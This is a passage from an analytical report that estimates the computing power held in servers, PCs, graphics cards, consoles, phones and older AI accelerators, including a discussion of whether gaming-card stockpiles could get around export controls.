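A few cloud companies own a large part of the fleet, but none discloses how many servers it has. DIGITIMES reports that cloud data centres took 57% of server shipments in 2025, up from 49% in 2024. Those shares include AI servers, which cloud companies buy disproportionately, so cloud companies probably own around half of the general servers.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) gave Amazon 34% of the cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 11%. If servers are split in roughly the same way, those three companies hold between a quarter and a third of the world's general servers, or 20 to 27 million machines. This estimate is rough because market shares measure sales rather than hardware and leave out the servers that Google and others run for their own services.

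Large cloud sites are also the busiest. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumes that average load rises between 2014 and 2027 as follows:

- Small and internal data centres: from 11% to 20%
- Colocation sites, where several companies rent space: from 21% to 35%
- The largest cloud companies' sites: from 45% to 50%

These are modelling assumptions, not survey results. If half of the servers are at the largest cloud sites, the average load across the fleet is a little under 40%.

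The spare capacity is therefore large, but owners keep some of it in reserve for busy hours and breakdowns. On the other hand, even a fully loaded server can leave its AMX units almost completely idle, because websites and databases involve very little matrix arithmetic. To use those units, a training program would have to compete with the server's normal work for memory, power and processor time.

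### Whether AI agents have raised sales

Sales of server processors have risen in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that Mercury found 20% growth in the year to the third quarter, and Jon Peddie Research's figures show 23%. Revenue has grown faster. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel's data-centre business took in 59% more in the second quarter than a year earlier.

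An AI agent alternates between running a model on accelerators and using tools, such as a web browser or a program it has just written, which mostly run on ordinary processors. Hsiao, an analyst at DIGITIMES, says that popular agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have increased reliance on processors for this work, leading cloud companies to shift their orders towards general-purpose servers. Jon Peddie Research also says agents have supported the growth, and IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) says it raised its forecast for servers without accelerators because of demand from agents and from running finished models.

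Sales of GPU servers fell by 10.8% in the year to the second quarter, while sales of servers without accelerators rose by 16.7%, so the growth didn't come from processors for GPU servers. Servers with other accelerators may have added to demand for processors, since their revenue more than tripled.

Agents are probably not the only cause. Stolarski and colleagues say buyers have been ordering early to avoid shortages and further price rises, which they think fits stockpiling better than a change in underlying demand. Hsiao adds that ordinary businesses have begun replacing old servers. Some of the growth was also expected before the year's agent-driven orders. In January, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) predicted that total server shipments would rise 12.8% and that Google and Microsoft would buy more general-purpose servers to run AI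 models.

Shortages have also kept sales below demand. Hsiao expected quarterly shipments to pass 5 million in the second quarter of 2026, but DIGITIMES later moved that forecast to the third quarter, citing tight supplies of memory, processors and the boards that carry the chips. Agents have very likely raised processor sales, though nobody has separated their effect from stockpiling and replacement. Even if agents account for all of the growth in 2026, they have so far added only about 2 million servers to a world fleet of 81 million.

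## Personal computers, gaming graphics cards and consoles

The world's personal computers and games consoles have a combined peak speed of about 19,000 EFLOPS at 16 bits, roughly six times that of the world's ordinary servers and equal to that of 19 million H100s. The true figure could plausibly be from 12,000 to 27,000 EFLOPS. Graphics hardware provides about 95% of the total. Recent high-end graphics cards, which are in fewer than 2% of PCs, provide about 15%.

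### How many graphics cards are in use

Most PCs have integrated graphics, a graphics unit built into the main processor that shares its memory. Gaming PCs and workstations usually also have a discrete GPU, a separate chip with its own faster memory. In a desktop, the discrete GPU sits on a removable graphics card.

The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research publishes sales figures for all these types. It counted 72.8 million PC GPUs for the third quarter of 2026, excluding data-centre GPUs (Peddie, 2026, *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*). The firm puts integrated units at 54.9 million, which leaves 17.9 million discrete GPUs. Desktop cards made up 11.2 million of these (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*), so about 6.7 million went into laptops.

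Graphics card sales have varied widely. Manufacturers sold 12.7 million cards in the third quarter of 2021 (TechPowerUp, 2021), but only 8.1 million in the same quarter of 2024. With estimates for the quarters between published figures, the total is about 240 million cards for 2021 through 2026.

Not all of those cards are still in use. The firm's free summaries forecast how many will be in use but give no current figure, and the forecasts have changed a lot. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (Jon Peddie Research, 2024) predicted 119 million by the end of 2028. Nine months later, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (Jon Peddie Research, 2025) predicted 163 million for the same date. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecasts 193 million by 2030, which implies that a card stays in use for less than five years.

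Many cards last longer than that. In *State of GPU Hardware (End of Year 2025)* (Bulatov, 2025), a game developer's breakdown of gamers' PCs, more than a quarter of the identifiable Nvidia GPUs belonged to generations introduced before September 2020. A reasonable central estimate is 200 million cards in use, with a range of 160 to 240 million. The central estimate is less than a tenth of the cards sold since 2000, which TechPowerUp (2023) put at over 2.1 billion.

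### Correcting the Steam survey

The best public evidence on which GPU models people own is the monthly hardware survey by Valve, which runs the Steam games shop. *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* (Andreadis, 2026) lists the 30 most common discrete GPUs for July 2026, which together were in 59% of the surveyed systems. The most common, Nvidia's RTX 3060 from 2021, had a share of only 3.88%. Weighting each desktop card's 16-bit speed by its share gives an average of about 45 TFLOP/s.

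The survey covers only Steam users who agree to take part, and people who play PC games own better graphics hardware than most. Andreadis reports that Nvidia GPUs are in 72.72% of all surveyed systems and make up close to 90% of the discrete GPUs, so about 81% of the systems must have a discrete GPU. In the wider market, manufacturers sell only about 29 discrete GPUs for every 100 PC processors. Applying Steam's shares to all the world's PCs would overstate the number of discrete GPUs almost threefold. Shipment figures avoid this error, so the survey is needed only to show the mix of models among cards in use.

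That mix is probably also a little too fast, because it misses basic cards in office PCs and old cards whose owners no longer play games. Sales data suggest that the survey doesn't overstate the share of new cards by much. Nvidia's RTX 50 series and AMD's RX 9000 series, both on sale since early 2025, made up 30% of the desktop cards in the July table. Manufacturers sold about 69 million cards of all kinds between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026, or 34% of a base of 200 million, and some of those were older models. If three-quarters of the world's cards match the Steam mix and the rest average 12 TFLOP/s, the overall average falls from 45 to 37 TFLOP/s.

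Estimates from the Steam survey also depend on which month is used. The RTX 5070's share jumped from 2.87% to 9.42% in February (Khan, *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*, 2026). It was back at 2.86% in April (The FPS Review, *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey*, 2026), then rose to 5.86% in September (Murtaza, *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam*, 2026). Gamers can't have bought and discarded that many cards. The February and September peaks coincided with surges in users whose language was Simplified Chinese (TechPowerUp, *Steam Hardware Survey*, 2026). July had no such surge, so it is a safer month to use, though ordinary months may undercount Chinese gamers and their newer cards.

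AMD's cards are harder to count because many of them appear only under generic names. The FPS Review found no entry for the RX 9070 XT in April, more than a year after its launch, yet Andreadis lists it at 1.40% in July. One missing model can distort the total. This card's matrix units reach 195 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, more than an RTX 4090's, and it accounts for about 11% of the computing power in the July table.

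### The top tier of cards

A card with a 16-bit speed of at least 85 TFLOP/s belongs in the top tier. Four models in the July table qualify: the RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti, and AMD's RX 9070 XT and 9060 XT. Together they were in 5.6% of surveyed systems.

The table leaves out several faster cards because few people own them. The RTX 5090 was in only 0.41% of systems in April. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) puts cards with 24 GB of memory, mostly the best models of earlier generations, at 2.32% in November. That figure is uncertain because the share of 16 GB cards fell by more than nine points in the same month without any matching change in the list of models, and TechPowerUp suspects a fault in how Steam reports memory.

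The top tier was in about 10% of surveyed systems and made up 16% of the desktop cards, with an allowance for other unlisted models. Applying that 16% to the three-quarters of the world's desktop cards that match the Steam mix gives 24 million top-tier cards, with an average speed of about 120 TFLOP/s. These make up 12% of all desktop cards but provide 39% of the combined speed.

### Why a laptop's capacity is mostly in its graphics

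Intel's Core i7-1185G7, a common laptop chip from 2020, shows how the two halves of a laptop processor compare. It has four processor cores that run at 3 GHz and perform 32 operations per tick on 32-bit numbers. Its graphics unit has 768 much simpler arithmetic lanes, each of which completes one multiply-add per tick at up to 1.35 GHz:

processor cores: 4 × 3 × 10^9 × 32 ≈ 0.38 × 10^12 FLOP/s

graphics unit: 768 × 2 × 1.35 × 10^9 ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s

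At 16 bits, the graphics unit doubles its speed to 4.1 TFLOP/s while the processor cores get no faster, so the graphics unit has about 92% of the chip's capacity. A processor core uses most of its area to predict what a program will do next and to keep data nearby, while a graphics unit uses far more of its area for arithmetic. The gap is wider in a gaming laptop. An RTX 4060 Laptop GPU reaches about 25 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, more than 30 times as much as the processor beside it.

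At recent rates, manufacturers sell about 28 million discrete laptop GPUs a year. If each one lasts five years, about 140 million are in use. The laptop models in the July table average about 26 TFLOP/s, but many discrete GPUs in older or thinner laptops are far slower, so 15 TFLOP/s is a better estimate of the overall average.

Intel and AMD sell around 225 million integrated graphics units a year. Six years of sales, plus Macs, which those figures leave out, comes to about 1.5 billion units. Their average speed is the least certain number in the consumer total. Basic units in office PCs reach only 1 or 2 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, but some recent Intel laptop chips have matrix units in their graphics and exceed 30. The average used here, 4 TFLOP/s, is a guess and could easily be wrong by half in either direction. Many new laptops also have a separate AI unit, which the total excludes because manufacturers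 design it to run finished models and little training software supports it.

The processor cores themselves add little. About 1.6 billion PCs at 0.5 TFLOP/s each come to 800 EFLOPS.

### Consoles

Console makers sell one design for years, so multiplying lifetime sales by a single speed gives a fairly good estimate of total computing power. Sony had sold 84 million PlayStation 5s by September 2025, and at recent rates will have sold around 100 million by the end of 2026. The standard model's peak is 10.3 TFLOP/s at 32 bits and twice that at 16 bits. If 95 million still work, they provide about 2,000 EFLOPS at 16 bits.

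All other consoles together provide less than half as much computing power as the PlayStation 5. Microsoft doesn't publish sales of its current Xbox models, but outside estimates are commonly about 30 million, which would add about 400 EFLOPS. Nintendo's original Switch had sold 154 million units by September 2025, far more than the PlayStation 5, but each one reaches less than 1 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The Switch, its successor and the previous generation of PlayStation and Xbox together add roughly 500 EFLOPS. The total for all consoles is therefore about 2,900 EFLOPS, close to the total for the world's ordinary servers. Consoles normally run only software that their makers have approved, so very little of this capacity is available to anyone else.

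### The consumer total

The table adds up the tiers for the end of 2026, using 16-bit peak speeds where possible.

| Tier | Typical hardware | Devices, millions | Average TFLOP/s | Total, EFLOPS | Range, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end desktop cards | RTX 5080, RX 9070 XT | 24 | 120 | 2,900 | 1,800 to 4,300 |
| Mid-range desktop cards | RTX 3060, RTX 5070 | 90 | 40 | 3,600 | 2,500 to 4,800 |
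| Old and basic desktop cards | GTX 1060, GTX 1650 | 86 | 10 | 900 | 500 to 1,300 |
| Discrete laptop GPUs | RTX 4060 Laptop | 140 | 15 | 2,100 | 1,100 to 3,200 |
| Integrated graphics | Intel Iris Xe | 1,500 | 4 | 6,000 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| PC processors | Four to eight cores | 1,600 | 0.5 | 800 | 500 to 1,100 |
| Consoles | PlayStation 5 | 365 | 8 | 2,900 | 2,100 to 3,400 |
| **All consumer hardware** | | | | **19,000** | **12,000 to 27,000** |

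Some of the errors will cancel, but the overall range is wide because an error in how long people keep their hardware would push the estimates for most tiers in the same direction.

The graphics hardware in the table would total about 8,500 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision, roughly twice AI Impacts' estimate for all GPUs in early 2023. That much growth is plausible over almost four years.

Integrated graphics is the largest tier, but its capacity is spread over many weak machines, and it takes 30 of them to equal one high-end card. The high-end cards therefore better indicate what someone could use for training. At the 50% utilisation assumed earlier for gaming cards, the 24 million high-end cards would sustain about 1,450 EFLOPS before losses from linking them together, the same as 3.6 million H100s at 40% utilisation.

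Cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of the graphics cards in the table until September 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency mined on them, switched to a system that needs no mining. Those cards can still train models, but the shipment figures already include them, so adding them separately would count them twice. Bitcoin mining machines don't belong in the count because their chips compute only one hash function, a fixed scrambling of whole numbers, and can't multiply matrices. Old comparisons that convert Bitcoin's hash rate into FLOP/s therefore count capacity that doesn't exist.

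### The best gaming card and an H100

The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is Nvidia's fastest gaming card. The table compares it with an H100. The speeds are manufacturers' figures without sparsity and with running totals kept in 32 bits.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, TFLOP/s | 210 | 989 | 4.7 times |
| 8-bit speed, TFLOP/s | 419 | 1,979 | 4.7 times |
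| 4-bit speed, TFLOP/s | 1,676 | no 4-bit mode | none |
| Memory, GB | 32 | 80 | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1.8 | 3.35 | 1.9 times |
| Link to other GPUs, GB/s | 128 | 900 | 7 times |

Nvidia creates part of the speed gap for commercial reasons, by halving its gaming cards' speed when they keep totals in 32 bits. The L40S uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090 but doesn't have that limit, and it reaches 362 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, more than twice the RTX 4090's speed. Nvidia does not limit the RTX 5090's 4-bit mode, so if developers learn to do most training at 4 bits, the card will come within about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed.

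Gaming cards' limited memory and slow links are harder to work around. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the model's weights, gradients and optimiser state. An RTX 5090 can therefore hold about two billion parameters during training, and an H100 about five billion. Larger models have to be split across chips or partly moved into the computer's main memory, and the gaming card's slow links make training slower in both cases.

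### Stockpiling cards under export controls

IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined whether Chinese buyers could get around US export controls by stockpiling gaming cards. It simulated three scenarios up to 2035:

- **Baseline:** Buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking tighter controls. IAPS considers this likely if the US largely succeeds in restricting Chinese chipmaking and leaves its policy on gaming cards alone.
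- **Massive investment:** Buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thinks this implausible, because the US would respond, and treats it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** Buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of their cards.

IAPS found that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards within ten years, though better enforcement could cut the number to about a third. The cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre chips. But IAPS estimated that a data-centre chip would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. It expected the stockpile to equal a fifth or less of the computing power of China's domestically made AI chips. That would still be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly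 and, within five years, to match the computing power IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5.

The GPT-4 forecast is plausible. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 80 TFLOP/s each, 29,000 RTX 4090s could perform that much computation in 100 days, ignoring any losses from linking them.

The estimated speed gap for 2025 now looks too small. Data sheets show an H100 as three times as fast as an RTX 4090 only at the card's faster 16-bit speed, which training usually can't use. With the utilisation rates assumed earlier, an H100 trains nearly four times as fast as even an RTX 5090. Nvidia's B200, a leading data-centre chip of 2025, has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 TFLOP/s. At 21% utilisation, the rate that the Beam report gave for the similar B300, the B200 would be about 4.5 times as fast as an RTX 5090, and at 40% it would be almost nine times as fast.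 The gap in 2025 was therefore already roughly what IAPS had forecast for 2035.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so matching it would probably require fewer cards than IAPS assumed. The five years have not yet passed.

IAPS also said that the incentive to stockpile gaming cards would depend on whether buyers could smuggle data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e of chips into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories. A gaming-card stockpile a fifth of that size would be 240,000 H100e, well under half of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that the smuggling has continued.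 Since January 2026, the US has also considered some data-centre chip exports case by case.

Peddie expects yearly sales of new cards to fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028, because demand from AI companies has made memory expensive and pushed card prices beyond what many gamers will pay. If that happens, a buyer who wanted millions of cards would compete for a smaller supply, and cards already in people's homes would make up a growing share of all existing cards.

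## Phones and tablets

The world's phones and tablets have a combined peak speed of about 9,000 EFLOPS at 16 bits, nearly half that of its PCs and consoles. Heat, charging hours, memory and upload speed would probably leave only about 40 EFLOPS sustained for training a large model, as much as 100,000 H100s provide at 40% utilisation.

### The Zhejiang University estimate

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Zhejiang University, 2025) estimates the total computing power of the world's phones. It argues that training on phones and other personal devices could get around the shortage of AI chips and training data. For each year, the researchers multiplied each maker's shipments by the average speed of the chips in its phones, then added the results. The total was 817 EFLOPS for phones made in 2020, 2,758 for those made in 2024, and 9,278 for those made from 2020 through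 2024. The speeds appear to be 32-bit speeds of the phones' graphics units.

The main text puts the average phone of 2024 at 1.38 TFLOP/s, which does not fit the total:

2,758 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 1.38 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 2.0 billion phones

Manufacturers sold far fewer phones than that in 2024. Canalys, a market-research firm, counted 1.22 billion, and the appendix to the estimate uses nearly the same number, so that figure is right. Dividing the total by it gives an average of 2.26 TFLOP/s per phone. At 1.38 TFLOP/s, the phones would provide about 1,690 EFLOPS. The lower figure may be an average across chip models rather than phones sold, but Shen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

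The appendix also shows where the high average comes from. These are its figures for 2024:

| Maker | Phones, millions | Assumed TFLOP/s per phone | Total, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 222.9 | 3.38 to 3.41 | 758 |
| Xiaomi | 168.6 | 3.38 to 4.95 | 703 |
| Apple | 225.9 | 1.91 to 2.29 | 474 |
| OPPO | 103.6 | 3.38 to 4.95 | 432 |
| Transsion | 106.7 | 0.05 to 0.67 | 38 |
| Others | 395.4 | 0.05 to 1.72 | 352 |

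This estimate gives every phone sold by Samsung, Xiaomi and OPPO the speed of those companies' best models, which makes the average Xiaomi phone twice as fast as the average iPhone. But PhoneArena's *Apple repeats as the top global smartphone manufacturer in 2024* lists Samsung's Galaxy A15, a mid-range model, as the fourth most-shipped phone of the year, and the A15's graphics unit reaches only about 0.14 TFLOP/s. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) describes phones under $200 as critical to the sales volume of Chinese makers. Samsung, Xiaomi and OPPO account for 69% of the 2024 total. If their phones averaged 1 TFLOP/s, which is a guess, the total would fall by half, to about 1,360 EFLOPS.

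Another problem with the five-year figure is that it assumes all 6.2 billion phones shipped since 2020 still work. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Installed Base Forecast by Operating Systems for 88 Countries* puts the number in use in 2025 at 4.7 billion, including some from before 2020.

### Thirty iPhones or five hundred

Shen and colleagues also calculate that about 30 iPhones match one H100. They rate an iPhone 16 at 2 TFLOP/s and an H100 at 59.3 TFLOP/s, the 32-bit speed of its ordinary cores at a slightly lower clock speed than Nvidia's data sheet assumes. Training runs on the H100's matrix units, at 989 TFLOP/s, while the iPhone 16's graphics unit is little or no faster at 16 bits than at 32, so the comparison changes by a factor of more than 16:

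- **Ordinary cores, 32-bit:** 59.3 ÷ 2 ≈ 30 iPhones
- **Matrix units, 16-bit:** 989 ÷ 2 ≈ 495 iPhones

The same correction applies to Shen and colleagues' claim that 60,723 phones could match the 2,048 GPUs that trained DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model. At 16 bits, matching those GPUs would take about a million phones. That estimate still compares peak speeds, and Shen and colleagues do say that their phones are working "ideally" in parallel.

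### Neural processing units

Most recent phones have a neural processing unit (NPU) as well as a graphics unit, and the NPU is faster for AI. It is a block of circuits that multiplies matrices using little power. Phones use it to run trained models for tasks such as recognising speech and improving photos.

Makers advertise NPU speeds in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), usually counting operations on 8-bit whole numbers. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists about 35 TOPS for the iPhone 16 Pro and 45 for Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, makers measure these figures under different conditions, so the figures indicate only rough classes of chip.

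Measured 16-bit speeds are much lower than advertised speeds. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured 12 TFLOP/s on a Qualcomm NPU of the same generation as the one in the S24 Ultra, with all the data already in the chip's own memory. In *Orion*, Kumaresan (2026) reports that the Apple NPU advertised at 38 TOPS reaches about 19 TFLOP/s, because it converts 8-bit numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them. If the iPhone 16 Pro's NPU also runs at half its advertised speed, fewer than 60 of these phones would match an H100's 16-bit peak.

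However, NPUs are difficult to use for training. Qualcomm doesn't disclose the instructions for its matrix unit, so Hao and colleagues had to reverse-engineer them. That NPU is also slow at the many training steps that aren't matrix multiplication. One thread of its general-purpose vector unit reached 0.033 TFLOP/s, less than a three-hundredth of the matrix unit's speed. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reports that Apple's NPU has no BF16 mode. Its 16-bit format can't hold a number above 65,504, so larger values during training can ruin the run.

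Apple's public software doesn't support training on the NPU either. Its compiler builds a model's weights into the program, but training changes the weights at every step, which would normally mean recompiling each time. Kumaresan used Apple's private interfaces on a Mac to replace the weights without recompiling. This cut the delay at each step from 4.2 seconds to about 0.5, and a model with 110 million parameters trained for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes. The Mac's ordinary processor still had to calculate the changes to the weights.

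A government could order a chip maker within its reach to open up its NPUs, which would remove some of these obstacles. A billion phones with NPUs as fast as the one Hao and colleagues measured would add 12,000 EFLOPS, more than the graphics units of all the world's phones provide. The subtotal below leaves NPUs out, as the PC total did, because nobody has shown that they can train large models efficiently.

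### Heat and battery life

The best evidence on sustained training comes from *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026). They used an iPhone 17 Pro, whose graphics cores contain matrix units. They trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a three-billion-parameter model whose own weights stay fixed. The phone began at 166 tokens per second, lost about half of that speed as it heated up, mostly within minutes, and then stayed at 83 to 89 tokens per second for hours.

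Pausing for three seconds after every step to let the phone cool made each step faster, but the phone completed over 20% fewer steps per hour than it did without pauses.

Adapter training takes about 4 FLOP per token for each parameter of the fixed model, instead of the usual 6, because the phone doesn't have to calculate changes to the fixed weights. The sustained speed was therefore

86 tokens/s × 4 × 3 × 10^9 ≈ 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP/s

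This leaves out arithmetic that the phone repeated to save memory. The phone's 16-bit peak is probably about 8 TFLOP/s, so utilisation was about 12%.

Other phones also slow down, by different amounts. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a trained model repeatedly on two phones. The iPhone 16 Pro lost 41.5% of its peak speed, while the S24 Ultra, with its screen off and settings chosen to limit heat, lost 15%. Generating text depends mainly on memory speed, so these losses are only a rough guide to how much training would slow down.

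An iPhone 17 Pro uses only a little over twice as much energy as an H100 at 40% utilisation to do the same training arithmetic. The phone drew about 4 watts above its idle level, compared with up to 700 for an H100.

The battery is a tighter limit. A full charge lasted 3.6 hours, enough to train on about 1.3 million tokens, so a phone in a long training run has to stay plugged in. Apple's software also restricted Geyko and colleagues to using the graphics unit only while their app was open and the screen was on. Android is less strict. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) puts the average idle time of personal devices at eight hours a day. A government that collected phones could run them all day. If it left them with their owners, it would get about a third of that time, and it would need Apple's help to use iPhones overnight without their owners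 opening an app.

### Memory and upload speed

The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory, but it shut down Geyko and colleagues' app when the app used more than about 6 GB. Standard training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so 6 GB holds at most 375 million parameters. At that rate, one copy of a 100-billion-parameter model would need at least 267 such phones. The three-billion-parameter model fitted on one phone only because its weights were fixed and stored at 4 bits each.

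Those phones would have to exchange data for every token. Suppose each phone holds one slice of the model and, for each token, sends 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each to the next phone in the forward pass and another 10,000 to the previous phone in the backward pass. Each phone would then upload 40 kilobytes per token. At 10 megabits per second, a plausible speed for a mobile connection, it could send the results for 31 tokens per second. Its processor could handle about 440 tokens per second, so it would spend about 93% of its time waiting.

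Compressing the data would help, as would home Wi-Fi, which often has a faster upload speed. Slower phones also produce less data to send. With these allowances, 15% is a reasonable guess for the share of their sustained speed that phones would keep when limited by upload speed. This guess doesn't account for owners unplugging their phones, which would interrupt every other phone working on the same copy of the model.

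Shen and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on up to 112 H100s in five countries, with 83% computing utilisation. This shows that training can work over long distances, but each H100 has 80 GB of memory, far more than a phone has. If a model were small enough to fit on one phone, each phone could train its own copy and share updates only occasionally, which would avoid most of the traffic between phones. Such a model would have to be hundreds of times smaller than one with 100 billion parameters.

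### The subtotal

Estimates of the number of phones in use vary. TechInsights gives 4.7 billion for 2025. SamMobile (2026) cites a finding by Counterpoint, another market-research firm, that more than a billion Samsung smartphones were active, 19% of the world total, which implies a total of over 5 billion. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) cites over 6.5 billion.

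The number has probably changed little since. Counterpoint found growth of only 2% in 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone now accounts for nearly one in four active smartphones worldwide*. IDC expects shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026, to just over 1 billion, because memory has become expensive. A round 5 billion is a sensible central estimate. It leaves out working phones that people no longer use, but most of those are old and slow.

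About 24% of active phones, or 1.2 billion, are Apple's. The other divisions in the table are rough estimates, and so are the speeds, which come from chip specifications. Tablet makers sell around 150 million devices a year, so about 800 million are probably in use.

| Tier | Devices, millions | Average 16-bit TFLOP/s | Peak, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones with matrix units | 225 | 8 | 1,800 |
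| Older iPhones | 975 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| Other high-end phones | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| All other phones | 3,300 | 0.6 | 2,000 |
| Tablets | 800 | 1.2 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **5,800** | | **9,000** |

The total could plausibly be from 5,000 to 14,000 EFLOPS. It is close to the Zhejiang figure of 9,278 only by coincidence, because that figure uses 32-bit speeds. At 32 bits, the phones in this table would provide about 4,300 EFLOPS, less than half the Zhejiang figure.

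The next table applies the limits one after another for a model too large to fit on one phone. It uses the iPhone 17 Pro's 12% utilisation for every device, since there is no comparable test of cheaper devices.

| Limit | Share left | EFLOPS left |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | | 9,000 |
| Heat and inefficient software | 12% | 1,100 |
| Eight hours of use a day | 33% | 360 |
| Leaving out the weakest phones, which have the least memory | 78% | 280 |
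| Upload speed | 15% | 40 |

At peak, the world's phones and tablets have the computing power of about 9 million H100s, but these limits reduce that to about 100,000. The lower figure could easily be four times too high or too low. If a government collected the devices and kept them plugged in all day, it would rise to about 300,000, and connecting them by cable could raise it further.

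## Older accelerators and supercomputers

Data centres hold millions of AI chips that are too weak to count as frontier accelerators. Those still working at the end of 2026 have a combined peak speed of about 1,100 EFLOPS at 16 bits, a little over a third of the total for the world's ordinary servers. If Nvidia's A100 and Google's comparable TPUv4 also counted as outside the frontier, the figure would be about 1,800 EFLOPS. Supercomputers add very little to this total because most use chips that already appear in sales figures.

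### From Nvidia's revenue to working A100s

Nvidia doesn't publish how many A100s it sold, but dividing its revenue from them by their price gives a fair idea.

Nvidia's data-centre division earned $6.7 billion in the 2021 financial year and $10.6 billion in 2022, including networking equipment. Epoch AI attributes 75% of the division's 2023 earnings ($11.3 billion of $15.0 billion) to computing hardware, and the table uses the same share for the two earlier years. Epoch AI puts the price of an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000, with a midpoint of about $12,200. The survival rates come from AI Impacts' bell curve with an average life of six years.

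The A100 first shipped in June 2020 and was Nvidia's main AI chip until late 2022. Its share of each year's revenue is a matter of judgement.

| Financial year, ending in January | Computing revenue, $bn | From A100s, $bn | A100s sold | Still working at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 160,000 | 45% |
| 2022 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 430,000 | 66% |
| 2023 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 650,000 | 86% |
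| 2024 | 38.9 | 5.0 | 410,000 | 95% |
| **Total** | | **20.1** | **1.65 million** | **1.3 million** |

At 312 TFLOP/s each, 1.3 million A100s provide about 400 EFLOPS. Epoch AI's price range alone would put the total between 330 and 490 EFLOPS. A 2023 guess by The Chip Letter provides a rough check. It put the public cloud's older GPUs at less than 10 EFLOPS at 64-bit precision, and it would take about a million A100s to provide 10 EFLOPS at that precision. The table lists 1.24 million A100s sold to all buyers by January 2023.

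Hardly any of these chips are in publicly known clusters. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks large clusters through public disclosures and counts only 41,208 A100s, about 3% of the estimated number still working.

### The V100 and the P100

If Nvidia earned about $6.5 billion from the V100 between 2017 and 2020, at around $9,000 per chip, it sold about 720,000. An older Epoch AI dataset supports this estimate, with 78 EFLOPS of installed capacity for the V100's generation in mid-2020, equal to about 620,000 chips at 125 TFLOP/s each.

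The estimate of how many V100s still work depends heavily on the survival curve, because all of them are now old and the curves differ most at old ages. The bell curve gives about 100,000 working V100s, while a Weibull curve with the same average life gives about 190,000. A middle figure of 150,000 would provide 19 EFLOPS. The P100, from 2016, sold in much smaller numbers and runs at only 21 TFLOP/s, so the surviving P100s add less than 1 EFLOPS.

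Research papers show the same pattern of retirement. Air Street Press projects that V100 mentions will fall 34% in 2026 and P100 mentions 36%, while A100 mentions stay flat.

### Millions of weaker cards

Nvidia has also sold large numbers of cheaper data-centre cards, such as the T4, A10, A40 and L4, mostly for running trained models and for graphics. Data Center Dynamics reports TechInsights' estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, up 42% on 2022, which implies 2.65 million in 2022. The Next Platform offers what it calls a wild guess that only about a quarter of the 2022 units had high-bandwidth memory, as the A100 does. If so, the other three-quarters were about 2 million cards.

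An estimate based on revenue is lower. Excluding A100 sales, Nvidia had about $3.4 billion of computing revenue in its 2023 financial year, some of it from the first H100s and complete servers. If $2.5 billion came from weaker cards at $2,000 each, Nvidia sold 1.25 million of them.

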